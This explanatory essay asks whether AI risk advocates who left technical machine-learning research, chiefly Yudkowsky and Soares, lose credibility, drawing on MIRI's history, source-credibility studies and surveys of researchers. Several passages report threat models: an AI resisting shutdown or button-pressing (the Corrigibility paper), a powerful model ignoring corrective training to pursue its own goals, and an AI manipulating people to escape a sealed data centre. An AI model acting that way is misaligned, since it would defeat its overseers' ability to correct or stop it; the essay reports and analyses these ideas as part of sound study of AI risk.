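# Credibility of AI risk advocates who no longer do technical machine-learning work

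## The advocates and how they came to leave technical research

AI risk advocates try to persuade the public, researchers or governments that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Some, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, helped invent the methods behind today's AI. Others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, did not become known for work on those methods and have since left technical research to argue in public that the technology will kill everyone unless governments stop it. Their history raises the questions of whether machine-learning researchers and policymakers give such advocates' warnings less weight because of it, and whether they should.

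Superintelligence means an AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every mental task. Nobody has built one, but former OpenAI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) says in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing each other to do so. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. The leading systems all come from deep learning, in which engineers set up a neural network with a vast number of adjustable values instead of writing rules for the machine to follow. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts those values step by step to improve the network's performance on training data. The resulting network may work very well while its makers have little idea how. Empirical machine-learning work means training, testing or measuring real AI models and reporting the results. A person's research record is their contribution to machine-learning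 research over their whole career, and their recent output is their empirical work from the last few years.

### MIRI's years of research

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was originally called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. That goal was almost the opposite of its present one. Yudkowsky came to think the assumption was completely wrong. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Malo Bourgon, 2024) dates the institute's turn to alignment to about 2003.

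Accounts differ on how long MIRI then spent on technical research. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) said technical research was its main focus from 2000 to about 2022. According to Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, the institute spent about 2006 to 2012 mostly building communities interested in existential risk and in better reasoning, and research became its focus only in 2013. The funder Open Philanthropy, which reviewed MIRI in 2016, also dated the start of full-time technical research to 2013, which would make the research period about nine years rather than twenty-two.

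The programme of 2013, which MIRI named Agent Foundations, consisted of mathematics and decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose). It dealt with idealised reasoners, including how a system can reason about itself or about facts it has no time to compute. Two papers summarised on MIRI's *Research* page illustrate the work. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Soares and four colleagues, considers a reasoner that must assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. The paper treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability on a given day as the price of that share. If the probability is 50%, anyone may buy or sell at 50 cents. The reasoner passes the paper's test, roughly, if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time (that is, efficiently) and has a finite tolerance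 for risk can make unlimited profits against its prices. The paper then gives an algorithm that passes. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors, examines what goals would make an agent shut down safely when someone presses a button, without also giving it a motive to guard the button or to get somebody to press it. They analysed several candidate goals on paper.

Neither project involved training a neural network, and that was deliberate. In *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, Soares explained that MIRI was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI unless someone found an approach more theoretically principled than the machine learning of the time. MIRI was pursuing alternatives to the method that later became dominant in AI.

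Open Philanthropy thought at the time that MIRI's research was unlikely to succeed. Its staff sent papers chosen by MIRI to eight outside academics and four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. They compared all the work under review to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy hedged this verdict heavily. One paper did impress its reviewer, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most favourable of the four. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was looking at it.

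In 2017 MIRI began a second programme, which involved much more programming but still avoided deep learning. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", meaning an alternative to gradient descent that people could understand from the start. His team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers, and he acknowledged that the resulting algorithms would not be classifying cat pictures any time soon. Outsiders never got to judge the results, because the institute had a new policy of keeping most discoveries internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, as Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the project had "largely failed". He could not tell whether the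 fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

MIRI's publication list follows the same pattern. Of its nearly 120 articles, more than 60 date from 2013 to 2016, only eight from 2018 to 2021, and none from 2022 or 2023. Because of the secrecy policy, the later figures understate the work done, but nobody outside can say by how much. The entries closest to deep learning are mostly conceptual. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), for example, analyzes how a trained network might acquire goals of its own. Its first author, Evan Hubinger, now leads alignment science at Anthropic, so some of MIRI's alumni did move into the mainstream of the field, though the two men who became MIRI's public faces did not.

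### The turn to advocacy

MIRI changed course in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. Bourgon wrote that its leaders did so because they had lost hope that anybody would solve alignment in time, and because the public and policymakers had proved more receptive to talk of extinction than the leaders had expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Bourgon also credited Hinton and Bengio, whose credentials are very different from Yudkowsky's, with public statements that "seemed pivotal" in getting machine-learning researchers to take the risk more seriously.

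Yudkowsky and Soares had a further reason of their own for leaving technical research. Both believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter.

A colleague at MIRI disagreed in a dissent attached to Bourgon's update, arguing that research remained the institute's comparative advantage and that it should hire more empirical researchers. The colleague thought the debate lacked technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, addressed to government science advisers and decision-makers in the labs. Public communication built on philosophical arguments was, in the colleague's view, a poorer use of MIRI's time. The dissenter was in effect predicting that the audience would care what kind of evidence it was given.

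The reorganisation took Soares out of day-to-day management. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) recorded that Bourgon had been promoted from chief operating officer and that Soares was now president. By the end of 2025 the institute had about seven full-time communications staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and a technical governance team that studies topics such as how to monitor AI chips. The seven papers on its list since 2024 deal with international agreements, the limits of AI evaluations and the computing power that AI research needs. Of a projected $8 million budget for 2026, MIRI allocated $3.2 million to outreach and $2.3 million to research, most of it on governance. MIRI still does some alignment research, but describes it as a fairly small part of its work. It is therefore slightly too strong to say that the institute no longer does technical work, though that is about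 right for Soares and Yudkowsky, its two best-known members.

### The book and the halt

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller that divided reviewers. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, and they say they mean this literally. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) summarises their argument. Companies grow their models rather than design them, so nobody knows in detail why a model behaves as it does. Companies correct unwanted behaviour with further training and instructions, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect those corrections to stop working once a model is powerful enough to ignore them and pursue some other goal. They cannot say what goal, and they think it hardly matters, because "happy,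 healthy, flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem", as Soares told Albergotti. In their view, the machine would take the planet's resources for its own purposes, no off switch would stop it, and sealing it in an isolated data centre would fail because it could manipulate the people around it.

They demand an international agreement to enforce a halt to the development of superintelligence. Gretta Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, had already stated the aim as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI's governance team has since drafted an agreement that would stop dangerous advances in capability while letting people keep using current, safe applications. Yudkowsky and Soares would not be satisfied with a slowdown, and they would close even companies that say they put safety first. Bourgon wrote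 that the halt should last only until human understanding had drastically changed, and that never building superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy.

### Who has done what

Yudkowsky and Soares are two of many advocates, and the others have had quite different careers. The table sorts nine prominent figures by whether they have a research record in deep learning and whether they have recent empirical output.

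| | Recent empirical output | No recent empirical output |
|---|---|---|
| **Deep-learning research record** | Bengio, Krueger, Tegmark, Coxon (until September 2026) | Hinton |
| **No deep-learning research record** | Cotra (unclear) | Yudkowsky, Soares, Kokotajlo (nearly) |

Hinton has one of the strongest research records in machine learning. He co-wrote the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, which calculates the direction in which gradient descent should adjust each value in a network. In 2012 he and two students built the image-recognition system that led much of the field to take up deep learning. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun, and won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and has since done far more public speaking than experimental work. His paper on a new training method,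 the forward-forward algorithm, dates from the end of 2022, so how recently he stopped technical research depends on what counts as stopping.

Bengio, the founder of the Montreal institute Mila, has continued in technical research. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer designs for AI. His name still appears on technical papers, though the head of a large group seldom runs the experiments himself. David Krueger trained in deep learning at Mila, partly under Bengio. His page at CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that funds his chair, describes technical research alongside outreach and advocacy. He also founded Evitable, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI risk, and is on leave from his professorship in 2026, so his place in the table could change. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made his reputation in cosmology and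 co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in 2014. He turned to machine learning in mid-career, and his recent work in the field includes a 2023 study with Wes Gurnee of how language models represent places and dates.

Jacob Coxon is the most recent of the nine to enter public life. He spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). *MathVis-Fine* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, names him in its reference list as one of many authors on OpenAI's GPT-4o System Card. His record is genuine but short, and it is hard for an outsider to assess because such a long author list shows little about what any one person did and companies publish only part of their training research.

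Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra fit the table least well. Kokotajlo told the senators that part of his job at OpenAI was to forecast the future of AI. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. Forecasting is research about AI, but it does not involve training or measuring models. The table includes the word "nearly" because *Taken Out of Context*, a 2023 paper he co-wrote, reported experiments on language models. Cotra has a degree in electrical engineering and computer science, and in 2024 she led the technical AI safety programme at Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker. METR's *Ajeya Cotra* page lists her as technical staff working on threat modelling and risk assessment. METR tests frontier models, so her colleagues produce empirical results every month, but it is much harder to say how much of that output is her own.

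The description "no longer does technical work" thus fits two groups of people. Hinton had a deep-learning record and stopped adding to it, and Coxon will be in the same position if he publishes nothing more. Yudkowsky and Soares also stopped, but their technical work was in mathematics and decision theory, and they had no deep-learning record. A researcher who dismisses Yudkowsky may be reacting to the end of his technical work or to its subject, and Yudkowsky's case alone cannot show which. Finding out how stopping affects credibility requires looking at people like Hinton, who had a deep-learning record before they stopped.

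## What credibility is, and the argument that it depends on current research

Hinton and Yudkowsky may both have lost credibility by leaving technical research, though perhaps not the same kind. A Macmillan social psychology textbook defines a credible source as one that people see as both expert and trustworthy. Expertise here means a speaker's perceived ability to know the truth, and trustworthiness means the speaker's perceived willingness to tell it. Leaving research can make a speaker seem less expert but more trustworthy. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he could no longer see the company's newest models, so an audience may think he knows less each month. He also gave up his salary, which may make the audience more willing to believe he means what he says.

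### How much the source matters

An audience discounts a claim when it gives the claim less weight than it would if someone else had made it. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss measured this discount by giving students at Yale the same articles attributed to different sources.

The experimenters first gave students in a history course a questionnaire that looked like a general opinion survey. It asked for their views on many subjects and how trustworthy they found a long list of authors and publications. Five days later, one of the experimenters came to the class as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets of four articles, each with a name at the end. Every article had two versions with opposite conclusions, and either version could carry either of two names. One article, on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic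 submarine, carried the name of either J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, or *Pravda*, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party. About 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and about 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy. The students gave their opinions again immediately after reading and four weeks later.

The table shows the results measured immediately after readers finished the article. Net change is the share of readers who moved towards the article's conclusion minus the share who moved away from it.

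| Topic | Trusted source | Net change | Distrusted source | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic submarines | Oppenheimer | 36.0% | *Pravda* | 0.0% |
| Blame for the steel shortage | Planning board bulletin | 22.9% | Anti-labour columnist | −3.8% |
| Antihistamines without prescription | Medical journal | 22.6% | Mass-circulation picture magazine | 13.3% |
| Future of cinemas | *Fortune* | 12.9% | Film-gossip columnist | 16.7% |
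| All topics | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

Only 61 students attended all three sessions, so each figure for a single topic is based on 25 to 36 readings and is very rough. The overall gap is more reliable. The students did about equally well on a quiz about the facts in the articles, whoever had supposedly written them. They understood the articles from distrusted sources but were less willing to accept the conclusions.

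After four weeks the gap had gone. Net agreement had fallen to about 12% for the trusted sources and risen to about 14% for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought readers still remembered the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with its source. They did not expect this where people associate a speaker so closely with a position that the issue brings the speaker to mind. Many AI researchers probably associate Yudkowsky with extinction this way, so any tendency to give his claims less weight may not fade.

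The experiment cannot show whether expertise or trustworthiness made some sources more persuasive. Hovland and Weiss asked only about trustworthiness, but Oppenheimer also knew far more about nuclear engineering than *Pravda*'s editors. They also acknowledged that they had not included a neutral source, so the gap could mean that distrusted sources were less persuasive than a neutral one, that trusted sources were more persuasive, or both. Comparisons between Hinton and Yudkowsky have the same weaknesses. An audience that finds Hinton more persuasive may be responding to his Nobel Prize, and it might find an unknown speaker no more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

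### How a layperson can choose between experts

How much weight the students should have given each source is a philosophical question. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, posed it as the case of a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. The novice cannot settle the dispute directly because most of the statements in it are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can check whether they are true. The novice may still be able to work out which expert deserves more trust. Jurors do something similar when they ask whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight.

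Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use, beginning with the experts' own arguments. A novice can seldom check the premises, but may notice in a debate that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as inconclusive evidence that the first expert knows more, since a practised debater can seem well informed without being so.

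Agreement from other experts also counts, as does their appraisal of the speaker, including formal credentials. Goldman regards a credential as a form of agreement, because the people who award it attest that the holder has mastered what they consider the fundamentals of the field. A machine-learning record works in much the same way. A senator who has never read a paper by Hinton can infer from his Turing Award that computer scientists vouch for him, but Yudkowsky has no equivalent credential.

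A novice can also look for interests and biases. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. People on both sides of the AI dispute have such interests. Staff at AI companies earn their living from the technology, and MIRI's staff depend on donors who fear it. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole discipline is much harder for a novice to detect, because the other experts the novice might consult will share it.

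Track records may be the best evidence of credibility, because anyone can check how some predictions turned out, even if only experts could assess them beforehand. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens and credit whoever predicted it. Yudkowsky and Soares can't earn credit this way for their central forecast, because nobody would be alive to confirm it. Critics therefore look at an advocate's smaller predictions, as Ben Garfinkel did in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*.

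Goldman's list does not include recent research. He defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. People who stop running experiments do not lose either immediately, though they may lose both over a few years in a field that changes as fast as AI. Goldman is guardedly optimistic about novices, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) expresses doubt that a novice who tries to choose between conflicting experts will reliably end up with a better-justified belief. On that view, a layperson who hears Yudkowsky and a sceptical researcher disagree should perhaps stay undecided.

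### Doing research and being able to talk about it

Someone who no longer runs experiments may still follow other people's. *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), distinguishes contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to a science, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with those who contribute. A 2008 book review in American Scientist gives the ability to perform experiments in a specialised science as the prototype of contributory expertise. In AI, the counterpart would be empirical machine-learning work.

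Harry Collins developed the distinction partly from his own experience. He spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves (ripples in space and time), without becoming a physicist himself. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype was already quiet enough, and that the 4-kilometre detectors would reach their target sensitivity through their greater length alone. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors would need. It had not. Barish agreed that power recycling could add new noise, but he thought that this noise would take hard work to deal with and was not a fundamental problem.

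Collins later passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in an imitation game, a test in which judges try to tell a pretender's answers from a real practitioner's. Collins and Evans (2015) report in *Expertise Revisited I* that the organisers allowed no mathematical questions and edited out obvious stylistic clues, and that Collins had by then spent nearly a decade immersed in the field. He found the limits of his skill when he tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself. He ended up in another heated argument with the physicists, and he and Evans call the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

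An advocate without a deep-learning record could in principle do what Collins did and then question researchers competently. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, accept that people with purely interactional expertise can make credible contributions to technical decisions, but think this is rare in practice. They also hold that expertise in one field carries over to another only if the expert can converse in the second. By that standard, the mathematics that Yudkowsky and Soares did at MIRI supports their claims about deep learning only as far as they understand deep learning.

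Collins and Evans offer some support for the idea that expertise must be current. They suggest, as an idea that still needs testing, that a person who knows a field only through its language would gradually lose command of that language, or come to speak a distorted version of it, without regular contact with people who do the work. Even if they are right, contact with researchers is what matters, and running one's own experiments is only one way to have it. An advocate who left a laboratory but discussed new results with its staff every week might keep up better than a professor who no longer heard from their students.

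Expertise does not always come with credentials either. After the Chernobyl accident, radioactive fallout contaminated the hill farms of Cumbria in north-west England, and government scientists had to decide how to manage the sheep. The local farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how the sheep and the rainwater behaved on the fells. The scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans conclude that the farmers had contributory expertise, in some respects more than the scientists had. The case may offer only limited encouragement to advocates whom researchers dismiss for lack of credentials, because the farmers had spent many years working with those sheep on that land, and nobody has yet worked with a superintelligence.

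It is unclear which field has the relevant experts. Collins and Evans separate two judgements that people easily confuse: which fields bear on a problem, and who is an expert within those fields. A researcher who says that Yudkowsky has never trained a large model is judging his expertise in machine learning and assuming that machine learning is the relevant field. Yudkowsky could reply that the behaviour of an agent far more capable than any existing model is partly a matter for decision theory, on which he has published. He would still need to know how today's models work, since his forecast concerns systems built with something like present techniques.

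Collins and colleagues also distinguish the technical side of a public decision, where only people with relevant expertise or experience are entitled to take part, from the political side, where every citizen has a say. Whether a superintelligence would kill everyone is a technical question, and whether governments should enforce a halt at a given level of risk is a political one. Lacking a research record therefore makes an advocate's forecast less credible but does not weaken the advocate's right to demand a halt. Politicians may reject expert advice as long as they do not misrepresent how far the experts agree.

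### How far a warning should move a listener

Probability theory offers a way to put numbers on a discount. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would be catastrophic, which is the same as odds of 1 to 9. When a speaker gives a warning, the listener should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio:

*likelihood ratio = chance of this warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of this warning if it is not*

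A speaker who would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 30% of the time if it were not, has a ratio of 3. A warning from this speaker raises the listener's probability from 10% to 25% (odds of 3 to 9). If the speaker would still warn 85% of the time when there was no danger, the ratio would be only about 1.06, and a warning would raise the probability from 10% to about 10.5%. The next table adds two more hypothetical speakers.

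| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's probability after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| Predictable | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| Ignorant | 50% | 50% | 1 | 10% |
| Reluctant | 30% | 5% | 6 | 40% |

A listener has almost as much reason to ignore a predictable speaker as an ignorant one who is guessing. Predictable speakers may know a great deal about AI but have a settled opinion or a job that would lead them to give the warning whether or not it was warranted. Ignorant speakers can improve by studying the subject, perhaps by doing some research, but predictable speakers need to show that evidence could change their minds. New experiments would not help them if listeners expected them to draw the same conclusion from every one.

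Some critics complain that Yudkowsky has never trained a large model, and others that he has been saying the same thing for twenty years. Only the first complaint is about research. As for the second, he did once reverse his position on building smarter-than-human AI, but that was more than two decades ago.

The reluctant speaker is the most persuasive of the four, despite failing to warn in most cases where the danger is real. Listeners might see Hinton this way. He spent his career developing neural networks and has an obvious motive to think well of them, so listeners would not expect him to warn about them without good cause. His advantage over Yudkowsky could then come as much from speaking against his own interests as from anything he knows.

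The same arithmetic applies when several people give a warning. Two discerning speakers who reached their views independently would each multiply the odds by 3, raising the listener's probability from 10% to 50%. If one just follows the other, the second warning adds nothing and the probability stays at 25%. Goldman proves more generally that a second opinion adds no evidence if its holder is just as likely to agree with the first speaker when the claim is false as when it is true, even if the two do not always agree. Soares and Yudkowsky worked at the same institute for years and wrote their book together, so a listener may reasonably count them as little more than one witness. Hinton's agreement is stronger evidence if he reached it independently, or at least tested their reasoning before he accepted it.

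### When the argument makes the speaker irrelevant

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a December 2007 essay, Yudkowsky argued that who makes a claim matters much less once a listener can assess the arguments for it. He imagined a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who knows nothing else should believe the geologist. But if both present full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out, the geologist keeps at most a small advantage. Knowing the speakers' credentials does not make their arguments matter less in the same way. If one has a good argument and the other a bad one, learning that they are equally qualified does little to rescue the bad argument.

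Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry by cause and effect. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts come to believe it because they have seen those arguments. An expert's belief is useful to a listener as a sign that such arguments exist. A listener who already has them gains nothing further from the sign:

*P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)*

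He illustrates this with a lawn sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and, when on, has a 90% chance of making the pavement slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise it to 90%, and the fact that it is night no longer affects the estimate, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler. In the terminology of probability theory, the sprinkler screens off the night, and an argument likewise screens off the authority of the person who gives it.

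The equation helps only a listener who can assess the argument, as Yudkowsky himself said. He remarked that to anyone else, technical arguments are just impressive noises. He also conceded that even competent listeners should defer a little to an experienced authority, who is more likely to know of counter-evidence that the argument leaves out. Some steps may also rest on intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. He thought people should trust a statement about probability slightly more if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if it came from Yudkowsky.

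How much this helps Yudkowsky depends on the audience and on the step in his argument. Machine-learning researchers can judge for themselves whether engineers understand why a network behaves as it does, so his lack of a record should hardly matter to them on that point. They cannot run an experiment to find out what a superintelligence would do with the planet, so on that question they must rely partly on intuition, and they may well trust the intuitions of people who have built AI systems over those of people who have not. A senator with no technical training will need to rely on authority much earlier in the argument.

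Scientists also use social cues when they judge work in their own field. Collins and colleagues report that gravitational-wave physicists' criteria for weighing one another's experimental results included a colleague's previous failures, the prestige of the university, the style of presentation and even nationality. An argument makes its author's authority irrelevant only to listeners who judge the argument alone, and these physicists did not, though they were as well equipped as anyone to assess the work.

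### The argument from current research

The case that leaving technical work weakens an advocate's warning can be reconstructed from these ideas as an argument with four premises:

1. Audiences judge warnings about AI partly by the speaker's standing.
2. A record of machine-learning research is a large part of that standing.
3. The record must be recent.
4. Nothing else makes up for its absence.

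If all four premises are true, advocates who stop doing technical work lose standing, and their warnings lose force. A critic might hold only some of the premises, and each might be true of some audiences but not others. For example, machine-learning researchers may care a great deal about a speaker's publications, while a senator may care more that the speaker used to work at OpenAI. The premises describe how audiences behave, so someone could accept all four and still think audiences are wrong to behave that way.

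The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because a single adequate substitute for current research would refute it. One candidate is borrowed authority, the support an advocate gains by citing or enlisting people with stronger credentials. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow authority when they point out that Hinton is worried too. Other candidates are a good forecasting record and an argument clear enough for the audience to check.

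Only the third premise concerns the effect of stopping technical work, and Hinton's case is a better test of it than Yudkowsky's. If audiences take Hinton's warnings as seriously as Bengio's, that premise is probably false, and researchers who dismiss Yudkowsky are reacting to something other than his departure from research.

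## How machine-learning researchers respond to warnings from outside their field

Machine-learning researchers say they would rather hear about AI risk from other researchers. In 2022 Vael Gates, who was not an AI researcher, and the AI researcher Collin Burns tested eight introductions to the subject on about 28 people, chosen at random from those who had papers at the field's leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, in 2021. Most of the introductions were short and aimed at machine-learning researchers. Gates and Burns published the results in December 2022.

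Everyone went through all eight pieces in the same order and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. The table shows each piece's rank on each measure.

| Author | Background | Subject of the piece | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Machine-learning professor | How larger AI systems differ in kind from smaller ones | 1st | 1st | 1st |
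| Vael Gates | Not an AI researcher | What AI researchers think about AI's future | 2nd | Joint 2nd | 2nd |
| Sam Bowman | Language-processing researcher | Why his colleagues should engage with AI safety | Joint 3rd | Joint 2nd | 3rd |
| John Schulman | Researcher and co-founder of OpenAI | Common arguments about alignment | Joint 3rd | Joint 2nd | Joint 4th |
| Stuart Russell | AI professor and textbook author | Why advanced AI may pursue the wrong goal | Joint 3rd | Joint 2nd | Joint 4th |
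| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher, formerly at OpenAI | Current work in alignment | Joint 6th | Not reported | Joint 4th |
| Ajeya Cotra | Analyst at a grant-maker | Why alignment could be hard with deep learning | Joint 6th | Joint 6th | Joint 4th |
| Joe Carlsmith | Philosopher | Existential risk from AI that seeks power | 8th | Joint 6th | 8th |

When Gates and Burns combined the three ratings, Steinhardt ranked first, followed by Gates and Bowman, then Schulman and Russell, then Cotra, and Carlsmith last. In written comments, participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and any emphasis on fear or existential risk, and they wanted realism instead of speculation.

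These results seem to support the second premise, that a machine-learning record is a large part of a speaker's standing, since the favourite author had such a record and the bottom two did not. But the pieces also differed in content. Steinhardt's posts hardly mentioned alignment and did not explicitly claim that AI might wipe out humanity, while Cotra and Carlsmith argued for that danger much more directly. Researchers who doubted the danger might have preferred Steinhardt's posts regardless of who wrote them. Gates and Burns did not ask whether any piece had changed a reader's mind, so a piece could score well by repeating what researchers already believed.

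The results for Gates and Christiano also fit badly with an explanation based on credentials. Gates did well with a 48-minute talk that dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout. The talk reported what machine-learning researchers had said in interviews, which may have made Gates more credible. The participants also knew that Gates was running the study and would pay them, though Gates thought they criticised the talk freely. Christiano had helped to develop the method of training language models on human ratings, yet participants liked his talk no more than Cotra's essay. None of the eight pieces was by Yudkowsky or Soares.

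### Swapping the authors' names

One reader of the results proposed a follow-up in which researchers would read the same articles with the names swapped, so that some would see Cotra's essay under the name of a famous machine-learning researcher. The reader suspected that researchers find a claim deep when someone they respect makes it but "speculative" when a stranger does. Hovland and Weiss had used the same method on their Yale students. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but did not expect to have the money, time or access to researchers to run the experiment, and nobody appears to have published one since.

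The experiment would need many more people than the pilot. Suppose each person rates one version of the essay from 1 to 7, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenters would need this many readers for each version:

*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 141*

A study with only 28 readers, in two groups of 14, would have the same chance of detecting a difference only if that difference were about 1.6 points, more than a quarter of the distance between the lowest and highest ratings.

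A third version could test whether a record has to be recent by attributing the essay to someone with a distinguished record who had published no experiments for five years. If readers rated it as highly as the version attributed to an active researcher, that would be good evidence that stopping technical work does little harm to an author's credibility. The main difficulty is that the experimenters would have to mislead participants, some of whom might recognise the essay.

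### Conversations with researchers

Less formal evidence comes from people who have tried to persuade researchers in person. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) described between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with doctoral students, while he was studying in Tübingen, Germany. They ranged from brief exchanges at a poster to long discussions. He found people more open to the subject than he had expected, but most of them strongly disliked alarmism. They took him less seriously if he opened with human extinction than if he opened with a technical problem, such as how to understand what a network is doing. Many of the conversations still turned to extinction after about half an hour.

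The academics also cared about where an argument appeared. They tended not to take blog posts seriously, but they would take a paper seriously even if it had not been peer reviewed. This would count against Yudkowsky, who published much of his best-known writing as blog posts.

Hobbhahn usually did well when he explained in detail how deep learning could go wrong, and he cited Cotra's version as an example to follow. Yet pilot participants ranked Cotra's own essay near the bottom. Academics may accept an argument more readily from someone in their own field. They may also find it more convincing in a conversation, where they can raise objections. Hobbhahn found that his pitch became easier over the years, but he could not tell whether this was because AI had improved, he had practised, or people trusted him more as he became more senior.

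Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, analysed interviews that Gates held in February and March 2022, almost all with researchers chosen from NeurIPS or ICML submissions. Gates asked what they thought of two arguments that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on: that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. Although Gates did not belong to the field, some researchers accepted each argument. The sceptics' most common reasons concerned the technology. They expected developers to solve alignment in the normal course of their work, to test systems before releasing them, or to avoid giving them objectives that would cause such trouble. None of these reasons was about who was making the argument, but few people would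 tell an interviewer directly that they did not trust them.

Five or six months later, 51% of the researchers said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures may be too high, because Gates had no control group and relied on self-reports. Even so, Gates evidently did not need a machine-learning record for researchers to listen. Shermohammed and Gates still suggest that a fellow AI researcher with a strong technical background may be the best person to talk to colleagues who think humanity will never develop human-level AI. They could not test this, because Gates conducted every interview.

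In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who rated their prior exposure as "expert level", two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

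These ten people may not have been machine-learning researchers. The question was how much they had heard or read about the arguments for existential risk, so a philosopher or a campaigner could have given the same answer. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that two people are too few to show a trend. They suggest that the experts were better able to engage with counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The experts may also have already known Soares's arguments, and so had less reason to change their minds.

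### How well researchers know the arguments

Some researchers may be unconvinced because they have never come across the arguments in detail. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Only about one in ten recipients responded.

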